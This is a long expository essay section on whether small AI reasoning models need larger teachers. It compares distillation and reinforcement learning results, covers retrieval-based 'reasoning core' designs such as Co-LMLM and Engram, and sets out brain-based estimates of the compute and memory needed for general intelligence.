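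Within about two months, other teams had improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which had brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 47% on AIME 2024. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, started with the same base. A standard algorithm took it to only 30%, but a series of changes raised that to 50%, in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. The largest single gain, 8 points, came with skipping problems that the model always or never solved. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also beat DeepSeek's result from that base, using a tenth of the steps. Neither came near the distilled model's 72.6%, but they showed that DeepSeek's result was not the limit of what the base model could learn without a teacher.

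*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, compares reinforcement learning with distillation on a 24-billion-parameter model. It found almost no gap on AIME 2024, where reinforcement learning alone scored 65.8% and distillation 65.4%. Reinforcement learning was 5 points ahead on GPQA but 6 points behind on LiveCodeBench. Using it after distillation raised the AIME score to 70.7%. Mistral's teacher was weaker than DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, which may partly explain why its result differs from DeepSeek's. The run without a teacher still used a larger model in the first round of choosing mathematics problems of suitable difficulty.

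Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model consistently beat its base model on this measure. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, by contrast, cannot make a model solve problems its base model couldn't, and mostly makes success more frequent.

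*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an exception. A curriculum controls the difficulty of the problems as training goes on. With 256 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its base model by 12 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the first score by 13 points and left the second unchanged. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the curriculum gained only 7 points on the first and none on the second. Small models can evidently discover some solutions for themselves, but how much they discover depends heavily on the base model and the order of the training problems.

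### When a teacher is worth its cost

These comparisons leave out the cost of the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, included it. The team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a curve for the student's loss. Its structure is:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

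L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The constants are fitted anew to these runs. G depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the loss the student would have reached alone. As N and D grow, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

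The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A smaller teacher trained for longer is as useful as a larger one with the same loss, so on this evidence a teacher doesn't need many parameters as such.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that training a student model directly on text always catches up with distilling it from a teacher, given enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only below a certain budget, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer trains a teacher only to produce one student, the student ends up worse than if all the compute had gone into training it directly.

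For predicting text, then, a large teacher can speed up the training of many students, but no student strictly needs it. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that large models are necessary to discover capabilities. But it concerns loss on English web text, and might not extend to long mathematical reasoning, where ordinary text contains few good examples and the teacher may supply something that more text would not.

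A teacher can also be too good for its student. In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student found its predictions too hard to copy. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found something similar with written solutions. They trained students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, using either long reasoning or short, direct working, and averaged the scores on five tests. These are the results for five of the Qwen2.5 students:

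| Student's parameters | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

This looks like a minimum size for learning to reason at length, somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but it is unlikely to be a firm limit. Training on one long solution for every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student to 45.9, above both of its scores in the table. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, and Li and colleagues suspect that small students often lack knowledge of the subject. VibeThinker-3B is stronger evidence, because it learned from long solutions even though its base model is the same size as the 3-billion-parameter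 student and belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family. Its developers trained it for seven passes in total, the last two on the hardest part of their material, whereas Li and colleagues made two passes over a small set.

The largest teacher isn't always the best, even for students that can cope with long solutions. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion.

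### Pruning and lottery tickets

Another way to get a small network from a large one is to prune it after training by deleting connections that contribute little. If most connections can be removed without harm, the finished skill doesn't depend on them, which raises the question of why people don't train the smaller network from the start.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) tested this. The procedure is to train a full network, delete the connections with the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and train again. The pruned networks reached similar accuracy to the full network in a similar number of steps. Some learned faster and did better on new examples. The hypothesis is that a large network contains a few small networks, called "winning tickets", that happen to have favourable starting values. A larger network contains more small networks, so it is more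 likely to include a winning ticket.

This is good evidence that a small network can learn what a larger one learned, given the right connections and starting values. But the procedure identifies those only after somebody has trained the large network. Searching for them directly would be hopeless, because even with just 100 connections there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 to keep, before considering their starting values. The hope in the 2018 paper was that researchers would learn to identify the right connections early in training and prune the others then. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems.

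The analogy with language models is loose, because the original experiments used small image classifiers and a winning ticket in a trillion-parameter network could still be enormous. But the experiments do show, on a small scale, a solution that is easy to train and hard to find, as the compromise predicts.

### Karpathy's staircase

In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a more specific reason for needing large models first. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his website, he argued that current models are so large because their training is wasteful. Developers train them to memorise the internet, where examples of thinking are mixed with facts that a reasoner doesn't need. Separating the two by hand would be far too much work. He concluded that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need large models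 to rewrite the training data into a better form.

Karpathy expected this to happen in steps, with each model helping to write the data for the next until somebody has a perfect training set. A network like GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would be very capable by 2024 standards if trained on that set, though it might score a bit lower on MMLU because it wouldn't retain every fact about chemistry.

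Developers do work this way. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba used two 72-billion-parameter models to write pretraining text on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and other models to score and sort the rest of the text. VibeThinker-3B's base model comes from the Qwen2.5 family, so it probably benefited from larger models well before it was trained on a teacher's solutions. HRM-Text, which has 1 billion parameters, did better on school mathematics than on MMLU. This fits Karpathy's prediction about GPT-2 fairly well, but only partly confirms it because the model was tested on a narrow range of tasks.

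Other parts of the work don't need a large model. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes using very small classifiers to filter web pages about programming. Four rounds of filtering raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on two programming tests from 41.6% to 46.8%, and larger classifiers brought no significant benefit. The team also had an earlier model write programs and kept only those that ran. A computer can check a program whatever the size of the model that wrote it, so in programming some of the improvement can come from checking instead of from a better model. Essays and business plans are harder to check, so Karpathy's argument is stronger there.

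His "have to" is still stronger than the evidence supports. Rewriting text well takes a competent writer, and in 2024 the competent models were large. People could in principle write the ideal training set, as they write textbooks, but it would take impractically long.

### The training bill for 3 billion parameters

Few parameters need not mean little training compute, as Llama 3 8B showed. Alibaba's pretraining dataset for Qwen2.5 contained 18 trillion tokens. The report gives that as the size of the dataset and doesn't list a separate count for each model, but the company's earlier practice suggests that the 3-billion-parameter model saw all of it. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), every standard model in the previous generation except the smallest trained on the full 7 trillion tokens, and the smallest trained on even more. With the usual approximation, 6 × N × D, pretraining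 Qwen2.5-3B took

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about what GPT-3 took.

The figure is too low for VibeThinker-3B, which Xu and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Alibaba made the Qwen2.5-Coder models by training Qwen2.5 further, and Hui and colleagues report that this added 5.5 trillion tokens at every model size.

| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
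| Qwen2.5-3B, general pretraining | 3 billion | 18 trillion (probable) | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, further pretraining | 3 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Both stages | 3 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2-72B, which wrote some of the pretraining text | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The base model of VibeThinker-3B took about a third more compute to train than GPT-3, not counting the further training its developers did. Running it takes about 1/58 as much compute per token as running GPT-3. At the speed Byrnes gives for an RTX 4090, a single card would need roughly 160 years to repeat the pretraining, though it can easily run the trained model.

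The total also leaves out Xu and colleagues' own training and the unnamed teachers. Training Qwen2-72B alone took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times the compute of both pretraining stages combined. How much of that to count toward the small model depends on the question. If it is divided among a thousand models that benefit, each one's share is less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain VibeThinker-3B's base, so the teacher hardly affects the average compute per small model. But if the question is what had to exist before anyone could make this particular model in this way, all of Qwen2-72B's training compute counts.

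### A necessity, or the route so far

None of these results shows that a small model must be derived from a larger one. To test this cleanly, researchers could pretrain a 3-billion-parameter network only on text written by people, then let it practise on checkable problems, with no larger model writing, choosing or marking anything. They would then compare it with a distilled model that had the same total compute, including the teacher's.

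The experiments without a teacher fall short of this because their networks' pretraining text may already contain larger models' output. DeepSeek partly addressed this by choosing a 7-billion-parameter base that Alibaba had released before the first reasoning models, so it couldn't have learned from their solutions. The model's rise to 22.3% on AIME shows that a fairly small network can find useful reasoning strategies on its own. But Alibaba had also used models to write some of the pretraining data for that generation, so even this base was influenced by other models.

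The case that finding a capability takes many *parameters* is weak, because a teacher's size made no difference in the Apple experiments once its loss was fixed, and reinforcement learning on small models has improved quickly. There is a stronger case that it takes a lot of *training compute*, since even the 3-billion-parameter route used as much as GPT-3. HRM-Text used far less, but larger models had written some of its training text, so part of the saving depended on compute already used to train and run them. A learning method as efficient as the one Byrnes expects would also weaken the case for compute. Evolution found the human brain through a very large search too, but neither its history nor that of AI proves that a smaller search was impossible.

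In practice, large models are the cheapest known way to produce capable small ones, so it makes sense to use them when a small model is needed soon. It is harder to judge whether this will remain true for capabilities that no model yet has, because then there is no teacher to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that going beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. However, a student can exceed its teacher's level, as some students in the Apple experiments did at predicting text. Further training without a teacher also raised the AIME score of Mistral's distilled model by another 5 points. VibeThinker-3B had similar training after learning from its teachers, so a 3-billion-parameter network may have developed part of its final ability without them.

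## A small reasoning core with retrieval

VibeThinker-3B does well on contest problems but has less scientific knowledge than much larger models. An obvious remedy is to let a small model look up facts. Under the reasoning-core proposal, developers would also keep most facts out of the model and put them in an outside store, so that the model's few parameters could be used for reasoning.

### Four versions of the proposal

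Karpathy calls such a model a "cognitive core", an idea he explained to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). In his account, pretraining does two unrelated things: it teaches the network facts, and it develops general procedures, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt. He wants researchers to remove some of the facts and keep the procedures. He thought that in roughly 20 years, about a billion parameters might be enough for a good core.

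Karpathy suspects that memorised facts can even do harm, because models rely on them when a task is unlike anything on the internet. For example, while he was writing a small program for training language models, coding assistants kept trying to replace his custom routine for synchronising the chips with the standard routine. He also thinks models use text in the prompt much better than text they saw in training, and he compares what they retain from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. Patel quantified the difference for Llama 3 70B, which has about 0.07 bits of parameters for each token of its training text but holds 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its prompt.

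The essay *A Technique of Pure Reason*, which appeared a few weeks before Karpathy popularised the phrase, bases its argument on the cost of running a model. It assumes that most of a model's parameters store facts. Those parameters make every token more expensive to generate, and reasoning models generate many tokens. The essay's pure reasoner would get its facts from search, software tools or other models that store more facts but reason less well. The essay concedes that nobody knew how to train a good reasoner without also training a good memoriser.

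Altman has described something similar as OpenAI's ideal. According to a comment on the essay, he wants a very small, fast model with superhuman reasoning, a huge number of tools and a context of a trillion tokens. At 320 kilobytes per token, that context would take up 320 million gigabytes, which is too much to hold in working memory the way a prompt is now, so the system would have to select what to read.

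Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain why the separation should work. They argue that a small network can hold what it needs to solve problems with checkable answers, because these rely on a few procedures that apply everywhere, such as searching, respecting constraints and correcting errors. General knowledge takes more room in their account because a network has to store a vast number of separate items.

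VibeThinker-3B's scores fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it because the model's developers proposed the hypothesis to explain them. The model also kept the knowledge its base had learned, probably from about 23.5 trillion tokens, and its reasoning may depend on that knowledge. A better test would give the model the relevant science along with each question and see whether the gap to larger models closed. Xu and colleagues did not report such a test.

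### Training a model not to memorise

DeepMind's RETRO (2022) was an early large-scale attempt to move knowledge out of the parameters. It split its input into short chunks, found similar chunks in a database of 2 trillion tokens, and used them to help predict the next words. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But RETRO still learned to predict every word of its training text, including facts, so its training did not discourage memorising them.

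One commenter on *A Technique of Pure Reason* suggested a way to discourage it: supply the facts during training, so that the network gains nothing by storing them. A method published in July 2026 by Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, does much the same:

1. A large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the facts in 60,000 documents and wrote a question for each fact. Two smaller models learned to do this and marked the rest of the training text.
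2. The new network learned to predict ordinary words, and to output a special token wherever a fact was about to appear. It received no penalty for failing to predict the fact itself.
3. At each special token, the network also learned to produce a list of numbers close to the one it produced for the matching question, and far from those for other questions.
4. The team ran the trained network over the text again and stored each fact under the list of numbers that the network produced just before it.
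5. In use, the special token triggers a search. The software inserts the fact with the closest stored numbers, and the network carries on writing.

The table compares a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM with an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same text. TriviaQA has general quiz questions, the PopQA questions used here are about obscure people and works, and SimpleQA has deliberately hard factual questions. The last column averages five tests of common sense and elementary science, where guessing would average 30.7. All scores are percentages.

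| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 55.0 |
| Ordinary network with passages from Wikipedia | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | not reported |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 55.1 |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | not reported |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 69.9 |

Co-LMLM beats a model almost five times its size on obscure facts. It also scores higher on SimpleQA than Claude Sonnet 4.5's public result, although that test is meant for models that answer from memory. Without the store, it does worse than the ordinary network on all three factual tests, so the training did keep facts out of the parameters.

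The last column is less encouraging, because Co-LMLM's average is the same as the ordinary network's. Versions trained only on Wikipedia also did no better than their ordinary counterparts. If memorised facts crowd out reasoning, a network that no longer has to memorise them should reason better. The networks are very small and the tests fairly easy, so a benefit might appear at larger sizes. The experiment shows that developers can take facts out without much harm, but it gives no sign that the freed parameters do anything useful.

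### A lookup table inside the network

DeepSeek's Engram puts the store inside the model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that much of language consists of fixed phrases, which an ordinary transformer has to piece together every time. In one example they cite, a network needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales.

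For each token, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn each group into positions in a large table. Each entry in the table is a list of numbers that the model learned in training. A gate compares the entries at those positions with what the network has worked out from the wider context, and reduces their effect to almost nothing if they don't fit. The network then adds the result to its calculations.

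The team tested Engram against a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Engram had 55 selectable experts instead of 72, and the 5.7 billion parameters this freed went into the table.

Engram did better on nearly everything, but it gained more on reasoning than on factual recall, which was unexpected for a memory. It scored 55.9 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9 for the other model, and 30.7 against 28.3 on MATH. On two tests of factual recall, it gained about 2 points on TriviaQA and only 0.2 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues think the table helps reasoning by reducing the need for the early layers to recognise phrases. In support, they found that the calculations in Engram's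 fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model.

This is better evidence than Co-LMLM's that separating memory from computation can improve reasoning. However, a table of two- and three-token phrases is far from an encyclopedia, and it can replace only part of a network. In smaller experiments with total size held fixed, performance was best when the table got 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and fell when it got more.

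Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93% of theirs. This suggests a fairly clean division between recalling facts and working with a text. The measure is rough because the network had never trained without the table, and its sudden removal may have caused some of the drop.

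A lookup can also reduce accuracy. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added memory of this kind to existing models and tested them on biology and chemistry. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions about laboratory procedures rose from 46% to 53%, but accuracy on a test of understanding molecules fell from 63% to 56%. The scores varied by several points between runs, so the drop may be partly noise. To address the problem, they added a separate component that determines whether to use the memory for each question.

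### How much a store helps models of different sizes

These projects each tested one or two designs. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues asked more generally how much of a body of text a model should learn from and how much it should keep in a store. They trained models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and gave them stores of up to 20 billion tokens. For each question, the software found the five most relevant passages and placed them in the prompt.

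To describe the results on nine tests, they added a term for retrieval to the usual scaling law:

L = P − C × N^−δ × S^−ζ × log(1 + ηR)

L is the model's perplexity on the right answer, which falls towards 1 as the model gives that answer more probability. P is the perplexity predicted without retrieval. N is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of training tokens per parameter divided by ten, and R is the size of the store in billions of tokens. C, δ, ζ and η are constants, fitted separately for each test. Everything after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval. If δ is positive, smaller models benefit more, and if ζ is positive, so do models with less training.

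Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests. On Natural Questions, a test of general factual questions, δ was 0.60. A model with a tenth of the parameters, but the same training per parameter and the same store, would therefore get four times the reduction in perplexity that the larger model gets. The formula's predictions had an average error of 6.3% on results left out of the fit, rising to 11% for model sizes left out entirely.

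With one stored token per parameter, the median gain from retrieval was 91% of the largest gain measured, and stores up to 20 times as big added little. On this evidence, a 3-billion-parameter core would get most of the benefit from 3 billion tokens of text. A store that small may not be enough for obscure facts, because a random sample of web pages that size will lack most of them. A larger sample may add only a few of the facts that any given test asks about.

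For models with 728 million parameters or more, a store made from their own training text gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of a store of unseen text. The models evidently could not recall many things in their training text without help. The reasoning-core proposal relies on a store to fix this weakness.

The results so far favour small cores, but the pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to error rates on the six multiple-choice tests. Both exponents became negative on all six, meaning larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. On two of the science tests, δ was close to −1, so a model with ten times the parameters gets roughly ten times the reduction in errors from the same store.

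This is a problem for the proposal, because a core is useful only if it answers correctly. A passage about the right topic tends to make several of the options more plausible, and the larger models were better at identifying which one the passage supported. If that skill depends on size, a store can't make up for a small network, because a small network will be worse at using it.

The result may not apply to a well-trained core, however. None of these models was trained to reason or wrote out its reasoning, and all used the same fixed retrieval method. Several of the six tests also depend more on common sense than on retrievable facts. When the retrieved text does contain the answer, even a very small model can often find it. Retrieved passages more than doubled the TriviaQA score of Feldman and colleagues' ordinary 360-million-parameter network. A decisive experiment would repeat the comparison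 with reasoning models of different sizes, on questions that require both retrieval and reasoning.

### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

The main objection to a reasoning core is that knowledge and reasoning may be too entangled to separate. Goedecke points out that people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and can apply them generally only after a lot of practice. A model might learn the same way, in which case removing the examples could also remove the technique.

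A model also needs knowledge to use a store. It has to detect that it is missing information, search for the right thing and determine whether the result is relevant. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. In 32 of these, the model searched at the right point but retrieved the wrong fact. In 12 it never searched for the fact it needed, and in one it had the right fact but didn't use it.

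Their examples show what the missing knowledge looks like:

- Asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director, but never the screenwriter.
- Asked who directed *The Photo*, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then described a photography magazine. A person who knew of the film would have seen at once that these were irrelevant.
- Asked who wrote *Rage*, it named Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that title. The expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, and at least five books share the name.

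Some of these failures look fixable without more knowledge. When the researchers forced a search before every answer, the model found the screenwriter, and half of the 12 errors of that type disappeared. But across the whole test, forced searches corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong, so a model still needs good judgement about when to search. Larger models might have that judgement because they know more or because they have had better training, but this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

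For his second argument, Goedecke cites research in which Anthropic examined the patterns of activity inside its models and found that larger models form better abstractions. In his account, a question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also has patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts and a small network can't hold them, no amount of retrieval will make a small core reason well.

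That evidence suggests a minimum size but doesn't establish one. It compares models trained in the ordinary way, and the smaller ones may use much of their limited capacity on facts. A model trained to leave facts out might form better abstractions with the same number of parameters. VibeThinker-3B's results in mathematics also make it hard to believe that 3 billion parameters are too few for abstract ideas in general, though contest problems require only a small part of the concepts people use.

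Supporters' best reply is that a core need not be ignorant. Karpathy spoke of removing *some* of the knowledge. A core could keep ordinary vocabulary, common sense and the main ideas of each subject, and look up only names, dates and details. A doctor can look up the dose of a rare drug, but will struggle to understand the entry without knowing what hormones are. Only the lack of such basic concepts interferes with reasoning, and they may not take up much room. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, even a 3-billion-parameter network has space for far more facts than any adult knows.

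Results on training support the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval could not effectively replace training until a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter. After that, each token in the retrieval store typically replaced several additional training tokens. A model apparently needs a minimum amount of training before it can use retrieval well, and small models now receive far more than that.

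With this concession, the disagreement is mostly about how much a core has to know. Goedecke concludes only that the most useful models will never be brilliant reasoners with almost no general knowledge. That seems likely, and it doesn't rule out a core that knows roughly what an educated adult does. Nobody has yet built such a core that is competent across most of the tasks adults do.

### Whether a core with a store is still small

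None of these systems clearly reduces the total amount of stored information. The table gives approximate sizes, counting two bytes per parameter and four bytes per token of RETRO's text. The table's figure for Co-LMLM's store includes only the compressed numbers used to search for each fact, not the facts themselves.

| System | Network | Store | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO | 15 GB | 8,000 GB | GPT-3, 350 GB |
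| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | 0.7 GB | over 58 GB | Ordinary network, 0.7 GB |
| Engram, 27 billion parameters | 42 GB | 11 GB | Mixture of experts, 53 GB |

RETRO and Co-LMLM have small networks but are much larger in total than the models they match or beat. Engram is the only one of the three that outperforms a comparison model of the same total size. It reached that model's final loss after 92% of the training, so a slightly smaller version might do as well as the comparison model.

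What these designs do achieve is to move information to cheaper hardware. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes Engram as needing a lot of storage but little computing, since each token uses only a few entries in the table. The software also knows which entries it will need as soon as it has the tokens, so it can fetch them in advance. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters, about 200 GB, to an 8-billion-parameter network and kept the table in the computer's ordinary memory. The system ran only 2.8% slower. (They were testing speed, so this says nothing about how well such a model would perform.)

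The retrieval table may not even need to fit in ordinary memory. *TF-Engram* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) paired a network of 600 million parameters with a table of phrases stored partly on a solid-state drive. Adding the table raised the average score on ten tests from 57.6 to 59.4 without further training of the network. This shows that the engineering works, but the gain is too small to make the model much more capable.

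Whether a core with a store counts as small therefore depends on which resource is measured. It needs little inference compute and little graphics card memory, but it may need a lot of total storage, since the store and the component that searches it are both part of the system. Singh and colleagues indexed their text with an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any of the models they were testing. For the 30-million-parameter model, indexing the largest store took nearly 12 times as much compute as training the model.

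The store need not be vast, though. A 3-billion-parameter core takes up 6 GB, and one stored token per parameter adds about 12 GB of text. With an index and a search model the size of Singh and colleagues', the total is roughly 35 GB, less than a fiftieth of the 2,000 GB that a trillion-parameter model occupies. The whole system would be small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. It would still lack most obscure facts, but people lack them too and are still generally intelligent.

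## What brains show about the minimum size

The human brain is the only system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, so it is a natural basis for estimating the resources a machine would need. Measuring it can show that a given amount of a resource is enough, but not that less would fail, because evolution may have settled on a wasteful design or one that suits living cells rather than computer chips.

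In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder who works out how many bricks would do the steel's job might become confident that 100,000 are enough, but still wouldn't know whether 50,000 would be.

The bound also differs by resource. A brain has an enormous number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, with at least 100 trillion of them, but the amount of information it has learned may be quite small.

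### Operations per second

Carlsmith's main method assumes that most of the brain's computing happens when a spike, a brief electrical pulse, arrives at a synapse:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
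| Total operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The spike rates are low because spiking uses energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure for operations per spike is based on counting a spike as a single addition, since it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. The high figure also includes how this effect builds up and fades over time, plus some margin for anything neuroscientists have missed.

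Estimates of the brain's computation may have missed a lot. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Some artificial networks that imitate a single neuron need 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ operations per second. Imitating all 86 billion neurons in the brain this way would take roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith gives less weight to such high figures. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ below 10%.

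Byrnes uses the same formula in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, with at most 10¹⁴ spikes per second and one operation per spike. He argues that even this is generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. A program that used the brain's methods without imitating its cells should save work in the same way. Byrnes divides his estimate by about 100 for this, a number he admits he doesn't justify. He concludes that 10¹⁴ operations per second is a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

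When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that a machine with human-level ability would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 3,000 times his figure, though for an easier test than his. He suspects the forecasters were assuming there would be no important new algorithms.

Even 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a lot of compute for a small language model. People speak at about 3.7 tokens a second, and a model generating text at that rate could have about 13 trillion parameters within this budget. So the brain doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter model could be generally intelligent, unless the model could compensate for its size by running many more times. Within the same budget, the smaller model could in theory generate about 6,000 tokens of reasoning for every word it spoke.

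### How much a person has learned

Estimates of human memory differ even more than estimates of computing speed, because they measure different things. One approach is to count synapses and assume that each stores a few bits. Another is to test what people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how the psychologist Thomas Landauer did this in 1986. People in his experiments read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they took tests that even a vague memory would help with, such as multiple-choice questions. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the time spent studying.

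The estimate was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes at most. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a network with about 500 million parameters could hold a billion bits.

This estimate probably understates what a person knows. The tests measure what someone adds to memory during an experiment, but recognising a photograph later also depends on years of learning to see. Merkle notes that the estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) mention a detailed published critique of Landauer's work, to which he replied, in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*.

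Their own study covers only language. They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning is a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. A dimension might be how large or how alive a thing is, but the dimensions are statistical and needn't have names. Picking out the right region takes about one bit per dimension, so the 40,000 meanings take 12 million bits. The sounds of words add about 400,000 bits, and grammar only about 700. The total is 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range from 0.8 million to 41 million.

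Byrnes reached his figure of about 100 billion bits by comparing people with GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 would shrink to 100 GB with little loss, and that it contained 100 times as much knowledge as any person about topics such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. That implies about 1 GB for a person. He thought this kind of knowledge takes up roughly a tenth of the cortex, which puts the whole cortex at 10 GB. As a check, he noted that someone would accumulate 10 GB by storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which struck him as rather high.

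A commenter objected that this assumes the conclusion, because it supposes that a language model from 2022 already held everything human-level language requires. Another commenter mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that those books would take up about 3 GB compressed, so he raised his limit tenfold.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Approximate size |
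|---|---|---|
| Language only (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 MB |
| Memory tests (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 125 MB |
| Comparison with GPT-3 (Byrnes, 2023) | 10¹¹ | 10 GB |
| The same, after correction (Byrnes, 2024) | 10¹² | 100 GB |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59,000 GB |

The last row uses a figure that Carlsmith quotes for the information in one synapse. This figure is probably a poor guide to how much the brain knows, since the brain may need many synapses to use one fact in different calculations. Byrnes gives the example of edge detection. An artificial network can learn it once and apply it across the whole image, but the brain seems to learn it separately for each small part of the visual field.

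### Whether one gaming card is enough

If a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and stores 10 GB of knowledge, its work would just about fit on one RTX 4090. On this basis, Byrnes was 75% confident that such a card could run a human-level system. He was 85% confident that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or better.

One of his critics pointed out that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense calculations, in which every number in a large block takes part. Most neurons in any small region of the brain don't connect to each other, so a card would have to represent the missing connections as zeros and multiply those too. The critic estimated that this raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 1,200 cards.

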